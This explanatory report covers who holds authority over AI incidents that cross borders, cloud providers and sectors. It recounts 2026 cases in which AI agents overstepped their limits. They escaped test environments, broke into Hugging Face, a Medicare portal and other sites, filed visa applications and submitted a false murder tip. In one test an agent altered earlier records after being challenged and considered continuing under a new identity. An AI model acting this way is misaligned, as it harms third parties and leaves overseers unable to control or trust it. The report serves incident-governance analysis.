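# Who is responsible when AI causes harm across borders, cloud providers and sectors

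## What does it mean for a gap in AI oversight to have no owner?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages, moving money or operating other software, without a person approving each step. A company in one country can build an agent, run it on servers in a second country and serve customers in a third. If the agent does damage, someone has to learn of it, find out what happened, stop it and coordinate everyone who is responding. Those jobs fall to many different bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) counts 144 bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI, in a sample that excludes the United States and China. Nearly four in five existed before they took on that role.

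A seam is a boundary between the responsibilities of two bodies, such as agencies, countries or companies. Most seams cause no trouble because law or settled practice determines who does what on either side. A seam is unowned when a necessary step in the response to an incident belongs to nobody, or to several bodies with no rule on who goes first. Who owns such seams became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents reached the systems of outside companies on several occasions.

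### The bodies involved

An AI safety institute is a government team that tests advanced models and reports what it finds, usually without any power to give orders. Britain set up the first. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), described it as "not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It is now called the AI Security Institute and belongs to the Cabinet Office. The US counterpart is CAISI, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

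An AI regulator enforces a law written for AI. It can demand information from a developer, require changes and in some cases take a product off the market. Few such regulators exist; Schwab and colleagues found nine among the 144 bodies they examined.

A sector regulator supervises one industry, such as banking or medicines, and can give binding instructions to the firms in it. Schwab and colleagues point out that a financial supervisor has authority only over the institutions it licenses, and that the reporting duties it enforces are still triggered by the events legislators first wrote them for. Even a serious model failure may trigger no reporting duty if it causes no data breach, suspicious transaction or outage.

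A cyber agency protects computer systems, mainly by collecting reports of attacks, warning possible targets and helping victims recover. In the US, this is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its alert of 30 November 2026 is typical of this work. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA had responded to numerous attacks in which intruders used AI agents, and it urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, improve detection and rehearse their response plans.

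Police investigate crimes and can search premises, seize machines and arrest people within their own territory. They look for a human offender, but there may not be one if an AI agent misbehaved without anyone telling it to.

AI developers and compute providers matter as much as any public body. The developer builds the model and often runs the agent too, in which case it can normally read the agent's logs and switch the agent off. The compute provider rents out the servers, usually as a cloud service. It can cut off a customer, but may know little about what the customer's software is doing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that some warning signs of an AI incident are scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model, so none of them sees all the signs.

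### Four powers, and the means to use them

"Authority" over an AI incident can mean any of four things, and a body can have one without the others.

The power to be told is a right to receive a report, so someone else breaks a rule by failing to report. The power to investigate lets a body compel logs, documents and testimony. The power to order a stop lets it require a company to shut an agent down, withdraw a model or disconnect a customer. The power to coordinate lets it assign tasks to the other bodies and decide the order in which they act. The lead authority is the body that a law or an agreed plan gives this power to coordinate. It need not hold any of the other three powers, and may only chair the calls and keep track of who is doing what.

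All four are legal powers, so somebody has a duty to comply. Technical means are separate. To stop an agent, a person needs access to the machines it runs on or to the accounts and passwords it uses. An investigator needs staff who can understand an agent's logs. Good technical means can also exist without legal power. The founding paper of the British institute, for instance, provided for channels to share information "on a voluntary basis", so a company that uses them to tell the institute about a failure does so by choice. The arrangement can work well for years, but it gives the institute no power to compel a company that declines.

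### Three ways for a seam to be unowned

In some cases nobody holds the power. For example, the same fault could cause minor harm through twelve companies' products in six countries, with no body responsible for combining the reports. Schwab and colleagues looked for such a body in twenty jurisdictions and found none. Every reporting duty they collected requires one actor to report on what that actor controls, so a harm visible only when reports are combined "has no addressee anywhere in the sample".

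In other cases, several bodies have the power to act and no rule determines which takes priority. For example, a privacy regulator in one country might order a developer to delete an agent's logs while police in another order the developer to keep them. Both orders may be lawful, and the company has to choose which to disobey. More damage may result when each body assumes the other is handling the matter, because there are no conflicting orders to draw attention to the problem.

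The last possibility is that one body has the authority to act and another has the means. For example, a court in the victim's country orders an agent stopped, but the only company able to stop it is abroad and outside the court's reach. This split does no harm if the first body can command the second, as a judge commands a bailiff. Otherwise, neither can complete the step, and in practice nobody owns it.

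The AI safety institutes are the clearest current example of this last problem. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body with a mandate to evaluate AI models, but only the European Union's AI Office can act on what an evaluation shows. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, made a similar complaint about the UK in July 2026. According to MLex's summary, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the UK's AI safety institute has world-class technical capacity but depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers one response, arguing that responsibilities should reflect actual control over models, interfaces and permissions. That would place the duty to act on whoever is able to act, though it would not by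 itself settle which government may order them to do so.

### Why several states can claim the same incident

International law separates a state's right to make rules about an event from its right to enforce them. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, a guide to how far a state's law reaches beyond its borders, sets out three forms of jurisdiction, each with its own rules. A state prescribes when it makes law, adjudicates when its courts apply that law, and enforces when it compels people to comply, generally through the police.

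The rules on prescribing are generous. A state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it wants to regulate, in the words of the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the field. Three connections do most of the work:

- Territory: the people, property or conduct are inside the state.
- Nationality: the person or company acting belongs to the state, wherever it acts.
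- Effects: conduct abroad has a substantial effect inside the state. Competition law is the usual illustration, since many states apply theirs to foreign companies whose agreements distort the home market.

A state can also claim jurisdiction when its nationals are harmed abroad or its vital interests are threatened. For a few acts that all states condemn, it needs no special link to the case. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six grounds. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists five in its guide for judges because it treats effects as part of the territorial ground.

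The ASIL wording and the Restatement also differ in substance. The ASIL wording refers to conduct "designed to have effects" in the country, and the US Supreme Court similarly referred to intended effects when it extended the main American competition statute to foreign conduct. The Restatement requires only a substantial effect. An agent that acts without instructions produces effects that no person designed, so a state where the damage occurs has a stronger claim under the Restatement than under the older ASIL wording. The Restatement's reach is open to dispute, however. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* presents it as the conventional wisdom while arguing that self-determination limits how far one state may legislate for people in another.

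An AI agent has no body, so it is hard to say in which state's territory it acts. Its conduct might take place where the servers are, where an engineer launched it, or where the systems it interacted with are. A lawyer could defend each answer, and each adds another state that could claim jurisdiction.

These grounds are not exclusive, so one incident can give half a dozen states a sound basis for applying their law to it. Their power to enforce that law is far narrower. As a rule, a state's police may not act on another state's territory without its consent, so very few of these states can physically reach the machines involved.

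### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Until October 2026, US officials had no agreed name for an incident in which an agent goes wrong with no attacker behind it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance published on 16 October by NIST, CISA and the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), introduced one. The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the term US official documents now use for what most people call AI.

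A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The actions must also breach limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge of it. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to harm an outsider or spread beyond the operator's own network.

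A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. For example, an engineer might discover that an agent in training had an open route to the internet for a week and happened not to use it.

Under the guidance, whether an event counts as a control incident depends on whether the agent's actions were "uninstructed." In what security specialists call prompt injection, a criminal hides a command in a web page, and an agent reads the page and obeys. The agent's actions then count as instructed, so the injection does not make the event a control incident. A lawyer's commentary in the National Law Review reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

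The agencies compared their definition of a control incident with the existing definition of a cybersecurity incident in US law. The law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that violates a law or a security or acceptable-use policy. A cybersecurity incident harms a system or its information, whereas a control incident is one in which an AI system causes the harm.

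An event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's network though nobody told it to. The attacks in CISA's November alert were only cybersecurity incidents, because the AI tools did what their human users wanted. A control incident can also happen without a break-in. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with permission to compare offers but not to place an order. If it orders anyway, through an account it properly holds, money moves and every computer involved works as intended. The agencies' own examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised movement of physical machinery.

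How far such an event falls outside the cyber agencies' remit depends on whose definition they use. The statutory wording is broad and, read generously, already covers an agent that breaks its operator's acceptable-use policy. But NIST, NSA and CISA say that the two categories do not cover exactly the same events, and narrower wording is in use. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation to a NIST workshop in May, separates incidents in which an AI system is attacked from those in which it does the harm. For the first group, it borrows a definition from the playbook of the JCDC, CISA's joint programme with industry, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and of whatever is connected to it. For the second, Raunak and Cihon had to offer a working definition of their own. At the same workshop, *800-61 and potential updates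 for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) described NIST's long-standing response manual as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. A cyber agency that follows documents like these has a clear reason to act when someone attacks an AI system, but a much weaker one when the agent places the order without having been attacked.

Another difficulty is that which body should investigate may depend on whether an adversary instructed the agent, and in the first hours nobody may know. Better drafting would not remove this difficulty, because only an investigation can establish the answer.

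### A test case

In a hypothetical incident, a developer in the United States runs an agent on servers rented from two cloud providers, one in Ireland and one in Singapore. The agent goes beyond its task, although neither the developer nor an attacker told it to. It disrupts a hospital supplier in Germany and payments at a bank in Australia. When the first complaints arrive, the agent is still running in both data centres.

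This is a control incident under the US definition. The German supplier sees only that its systems are failing, so it has good reason to suspect a hacker. Five states have grounds to apply their law, and each can act directly on a different part of the problem.

| State | Link to the incident | Grounds for applying its law | What it can reach at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer | Territory, nationality | The developer's staff, logs and off switch |
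| Ireland | The first cloud provider's servers | Territory | Those servers |
| Singapore | The second cloud provider's servers | Territory | Those servers |
| Germany | The hospital supplier | Effects, harm to nationals | The supplier's own systems |
| Australia | The bank | Effects, harm to nationals | The bank's own systems |

The example spreads the agent over two clouds because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) judges, an incident involving distributed copies of an AI system would almost certainly cross national borders. Participants in the May workshop noted that an agent can have access to many tools and connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If Irish authorities had the servers in Ireland disconnected, the agent could continue from Singapore with any passwords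 it had already collected. The American developer could perhaps stop the agent in a minute if its off switch still works. Germany and Australia, where the damage is, can only disconnect the victims' systems.

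## Who took charge when AI agents reached other companies and countries in 2026?

In the test case, the victims can see the damage, but only the developer can see the cause. Something similar happened in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For several days, each company had half of the explanation and did not know the other half existed.

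### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was a research model that the company never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet, but they found a way onto it. OpenAI's technical report dates their intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

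OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July over what agents were doing inside its network. While investigating on 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies realised only then that they were probably working on the same incident. According to OpenAI, nobody outside the two companies made the connection. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

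OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signals, and OpenAI has given dates for them. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the security tests, but they advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out an internal service, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service down and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

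On 5 July, six days before anything happened to Hugging Face, responders uncovered events that would probably have met the October US definition of a control incident. But the events took place inside one company, so no public body could have learned of them unless OpenAI chose to tell it.

In its account of its initial response, OpenAI mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the maker of the software that the agents had exploited, but no public body. OpenAI also made the decisions to stop. It ended the active test runs soon after the alert, reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, and halted all training and use of the model itself on 25 July. Even with full access to its own machines, the company needed more than a week to find everything that was running, and on 29 July it shut down one more copy from the same family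 that it had overlooked.

The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Two of the three investigators came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May.

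Law enforcement had the authority to investigate Hugging Face's complaint but no suspect, because OpenAI, which held the logs, had not yet realised that it was behind the intrusion. No person had intended the intrusion, and after OpenAI acknowledged its role, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

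### The Medicare statistics portal

By then, OpenAI's agents had reached a government, although nobody knew it. On 18 June, early on 19 June in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

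No Australian official noticed. OpenAI came across the breach in a retrospective review of old agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November give the sequence after that, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day:

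- 11 September: staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms the flaw and rates the impact as low. At 5.26pm the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, learns of the incident. At 6pm the portal goes offline.
- 16 September: ASD contacts OpenAI's Australian team to ask for context.
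- 17 September: ASD helps to arrange a call with OpenAI's security staff in San Francisco, to take place five days later.
- 19 September: the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, along with a taskforce and a forensic investigation that the Australian Signals Directorate would assist.

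Services Australia owned the portal, so it needed no special power to take it offline. ASD approached OpenAI with a request. The briefing prepared for the responsible minister on 18 September described the breach as having no regulatory implications, but within weeks the government was considering whether the agent's actions had broken Australian law.

The AI Safety Institute heard late because Services Australia had treated the matter as a cybersecurity incident. On 19 September someone in the minister's office asked the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, whether he had involved the institute. He replied that he had not, because the work so far had focused on getting the incident "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". He offered to contact the institute the following week. The minister's office suggested Monday, because "we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's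 general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards. Several bodies had a legitimate interest in the breach, and their messages show that officials were still working out whom to tell during the response.

They had the same trouble controlling publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and promised to report further ones within six or twelve business days, depending on how much investigation each needed. McDonald told the minister's office that he would ask the company to publish nothing about Medicare without mutual agreement. The documents described by Information Age don't show that Canberra had any power to require this.

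The most direct evidence about the delay came from a hearing of the parliamentary joint select committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, which he accepted was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

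Albanese had spoken of Medicare and three other websites, but by the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. All of this information comes from OpenAI's own account of its logs.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now meant to go through "all the right channels", so that several parts of government would hear of an incident. In September it had used one public inbox, and the message took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The problem was partly within the Australian government, where several bodies had a role and it was unclear in what order to involve them. Responsibility was also split across borders, because the Australian government had the authority to investigate but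 the evidence was in San Francisco.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on cases in which Claude had taken actions on outside websites that it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, that Anthropic named none of the outside parties because some had asked it not to. Two cases are known in some detail because the agencies involved discussed them publicly.

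One of the organisations reached was the State Department, which received 20 visa applications from Anthropic's agents through a public form. The department processed none of them because all 20 were incomplete, according to a spokesman cited in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The dates are uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on an opinion site that cites a department official, puts 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places all of them in 2026. If the August 2025 date is right, the department had 19 of the applications for more than a year before anyone recognised that an AI had submitted them.

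The other was the Philadelphia police. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for information about an unsolved murder, and the model filled it in with a claim to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. A spam filter caught the message before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The two sides met on 8 October, and the police published a statement on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

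Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide until Anthropic contacted them. Anderson reported for the Associated Press, in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, that they then searched their records, found the tip and confirmed that it had gone no further. The department's published account mentions no use of police powers against the company. Anthropic said the model had been producing sample content rather than trying to mislead anyone, which leaves detectives with no obvious person to question.

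Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, the State Department on 8 October and the White House's Super Intelligence Force on 9 October. The Force, which replied that such notification was "not optional", had been created five days earlier, after Anthropic found the incidents in late September. Each agency could see only what had happened on its own website, and until the White House briefing only Anthropic had the full list. In cases like this, nobody outside the company has the job of putting the reports together.

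Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI's agents had also interfered with websites of the Commerce Department (which CAISSI is part of) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US financial markets regulator).

Anthropic judged that its newly reported cases had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be fair, but such judgements can affect whether an event counts as a control incident, because the October definition covers only "significant" actions. For events like these, the developer is the first to decide what is significant and sometimes the only one who can.

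### Breaches during tests with an outside evaluator

Anthropic's more serious incidents came from tests it ran with an outside firm, Irregular. Irregular built exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access, and in three cases Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

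Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July, and the company halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had found all three breaches, the earliest of which dated from April. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the victims, and on 30 July it published its findings. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the breaches, and it was still trying to reach the third.

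In one of the three cases, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. PyPI's automated defences removed the package after about an hour, faster than any of the other incidents was contained. The removal did not depend on knowing who had uploaded the package or why.

Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts had also missed a fourth breach, which took place in January. The company found it while gathering transcripts for a METR investigation in August, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It has since notified everyone affected. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and allows staff to share confidential information. These terms are broader than the six days it had on OpenAI's premises, but METR still has only the access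 that the company under investigation agreed to give.

The same evaluator built all four exercises. In its July post, Anthropic acknowledged that either it or the evaluator could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely, for example by checking the network connections beforehand or reading the logs more closely. Evidently neither had made sure that the other was checking, which left a gap in responsibility between the two private companies. Anthropic has since tried to settle who is responsible. It decided to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and it now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models with the cyber safeguards off.

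The July post lists the evaluator, the victims and PyPI among those Anthropic notified, but no government body. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, later sent Anthropic a follow-up letter that raised disclosure to government bodies and complained that the company had not fully answered some questions.

Anthropic also changed its assessment of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The difference matters for the October definition. The instructions were to attack, and they set no limit on where the model could look. In the July account, the agent did roughly what it was told in a badly built exercise. In the later account, it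 continued despite good evidence that it had left the exercise, which looks much more like a control incident. Anyone who had used the July account to decide which agency should take the case might have chosen the wrong one.

Google appears to have had a similar case. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The item does not say when this was discovered or identify anyone Google told. It calls the episode the first known case of its kind, but the breach that Anthropic found in August had happened four months earlier.

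### When the government's tester ran the agent

The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5. It reported the incident on 4 August and had deliberately given the agent internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one episode, the agent contacted real people and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. After its actions were challenged, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity, according to the American broadcaster KRDO, which drew on the institute's account.

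Anthropic responded that the institute had tested the model under "deliberately permissive conditions", with safeguards removed and no specific restrictions on how it should use the internet. Anthropic had supplied the model, but the institute ran the agent and set its limits, which made the institute the "operator" in the terms of the US guidance. If a company had been the operator, people would have looked to the institute for an expert opinion on what went wrong.

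No obvious body could do the same for the institute. As part of the government, it answers to ministers and, through them, to Parliament. They can demand an explanation, but this political supervision doesn't provide an independent investigator who can read an agent's logs. General criminal and data protection law presumably still protects the people the agent contacted. The only outside technical review announced so far is Anthropic's planned assessment of the transcripts, and Anthropic is itself a developer that the institute checks. The institute did make the incident public, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with theirs, but nobody outside it appears to have the standing job of investigating how it runs its tests.

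### How long each step took

The table shows how long the company that ran the agent took to detect the event, how long after detection the affected party was first notified, and how long after that notice the company's role was first publicly disclosed.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 1 day |
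| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic, three test breaches | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic, fourth test breach | About 7 months | | |
| Anthropic, visa applications | About 4 months for the one in May | At least 8 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |

Detection was the slowest step in every case. Most of the long delays ended only because OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed old records after the attack on Hugging Face. The table can therefore include only incidents that someone searched for, and it probably understates how long incidents stay hidden.

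The delay between detecting a breach and notifying the victim was more a matter of choice. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of its own alert but took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia, even though it found the Medicare breach after the July attack had shown what was at stake. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already announced a break-in and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia was investigating. Victims who had noticed nothing most needed to be told but were least able to press for it.

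The organisations that acted promptly already controlled the systems involved. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own network, and Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it first suspected a problem. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw, then took the portal offline that evening, 34 minutes after ASD learned of the breach. By then, the agent's visit was almost three months old and OpenAI had reported no sign of continuing access. Australia had nothing left to stop, so it remained unknown whether an Australian government order would have worked in San Francisco.

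## Who has to be told of an AI incident, and how soon?

As of December 2026, duties to report AI incidents to public bodies come from two groups of laws. AI laws require model developers to report, mostly after very serious harm. Cybersecurity and sector laws require companies to report failures of their own systems or products, and they set shorter deadlines. The table lists the main duties. Most deadlines run from when the company learns of the event.

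| Rule and status | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Same definition | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
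| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (largely postponed) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | 2, 10 or 15 days |
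| EU, NIS2 (in force through national laws) | Larger organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | National cyber authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later |
| EU, DORA (in force) | Financial firms | Major technology incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices | Exploited flaw or severe security incident | National response team and the EU cyber agency, ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
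| US, CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical-infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| Australia, critical-infrastructure law (in force) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Cyber incident affecting the asset | Australian Signals Directorate | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours |

### What AI developers must report

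California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on public bodies to check their claims, an approach that Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, present as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Incident reports are part of that evidence, but only four kinds of event qualify as a "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
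- A catastrophic risk materialises. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

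The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet this definition, so it speeds up some reports without adding any.

Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that the definition covered it. Nobody had been hurt, so the incident could qualify only under the part of the definition about deception. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk, because the attack did little damage and came nowhere near killing 50 people. California officials later said that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

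Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company may need a full investigation to know whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased, even though a report is meant to start an investigation. Companies also have to report little more than a date and a short summary.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition, including its gap. New York's final RAISE Act dropped an earlier test based on 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the act's reporting deadline as 72 hours, much shorter than California's, but no deadline applies to an event outside the definition. The same goes for Illinois' SB 315. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override all three state laws on incident reporting. A LessWrong post, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, warns that the override could survive even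 if a court struck down the federal transparency duties meant to replace the state laws.

The EU's main reporting duty in force is in Article 55 of the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

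The Act sets no number of days for these providers. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives them 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Follow-up reports are due at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

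The code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves them out and lists only the other harms. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that did no lasting damage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research group LawAI, suggests that this kind of uncertainty has already affected what companies report. OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, as GovAI notes, but it did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. According to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach.

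Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty applies to little. Under the omnibus, some providers, mainly companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Schwab and colleagues note that the deadlines stay the same. Across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, they found only three provisions that state both a reporting period and a penalty for not reporting, including Article 73 and the omnibus provision.

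Article 55 and the American state laws apply only to companies that build very large models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out much of the danger. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June of a computer worm that was driven by publicly available models on local machines and adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the companies that published the models might never learn of it, and the person running the worm would have no duty to report under these laws.

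### What victims and manufacturers must report

Cybersecurity laws require organisations to report incidents whether or not anyone knows that AI was involved. Under NIS2, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries may be affected. It must send a fuller assessment within 72 hours. DORA is stricter for banks and insurers because a payment failure can spread within hours.

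The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, so if an agent exploits an unknown flaw in software, the software's manufacturer may be the one that has to report. But the law counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a "malicious actor" has used it, and it is unclear whether an agent that nobody instructed qualifies. The manufacturer might still have to report the event separately as a severe security incident.

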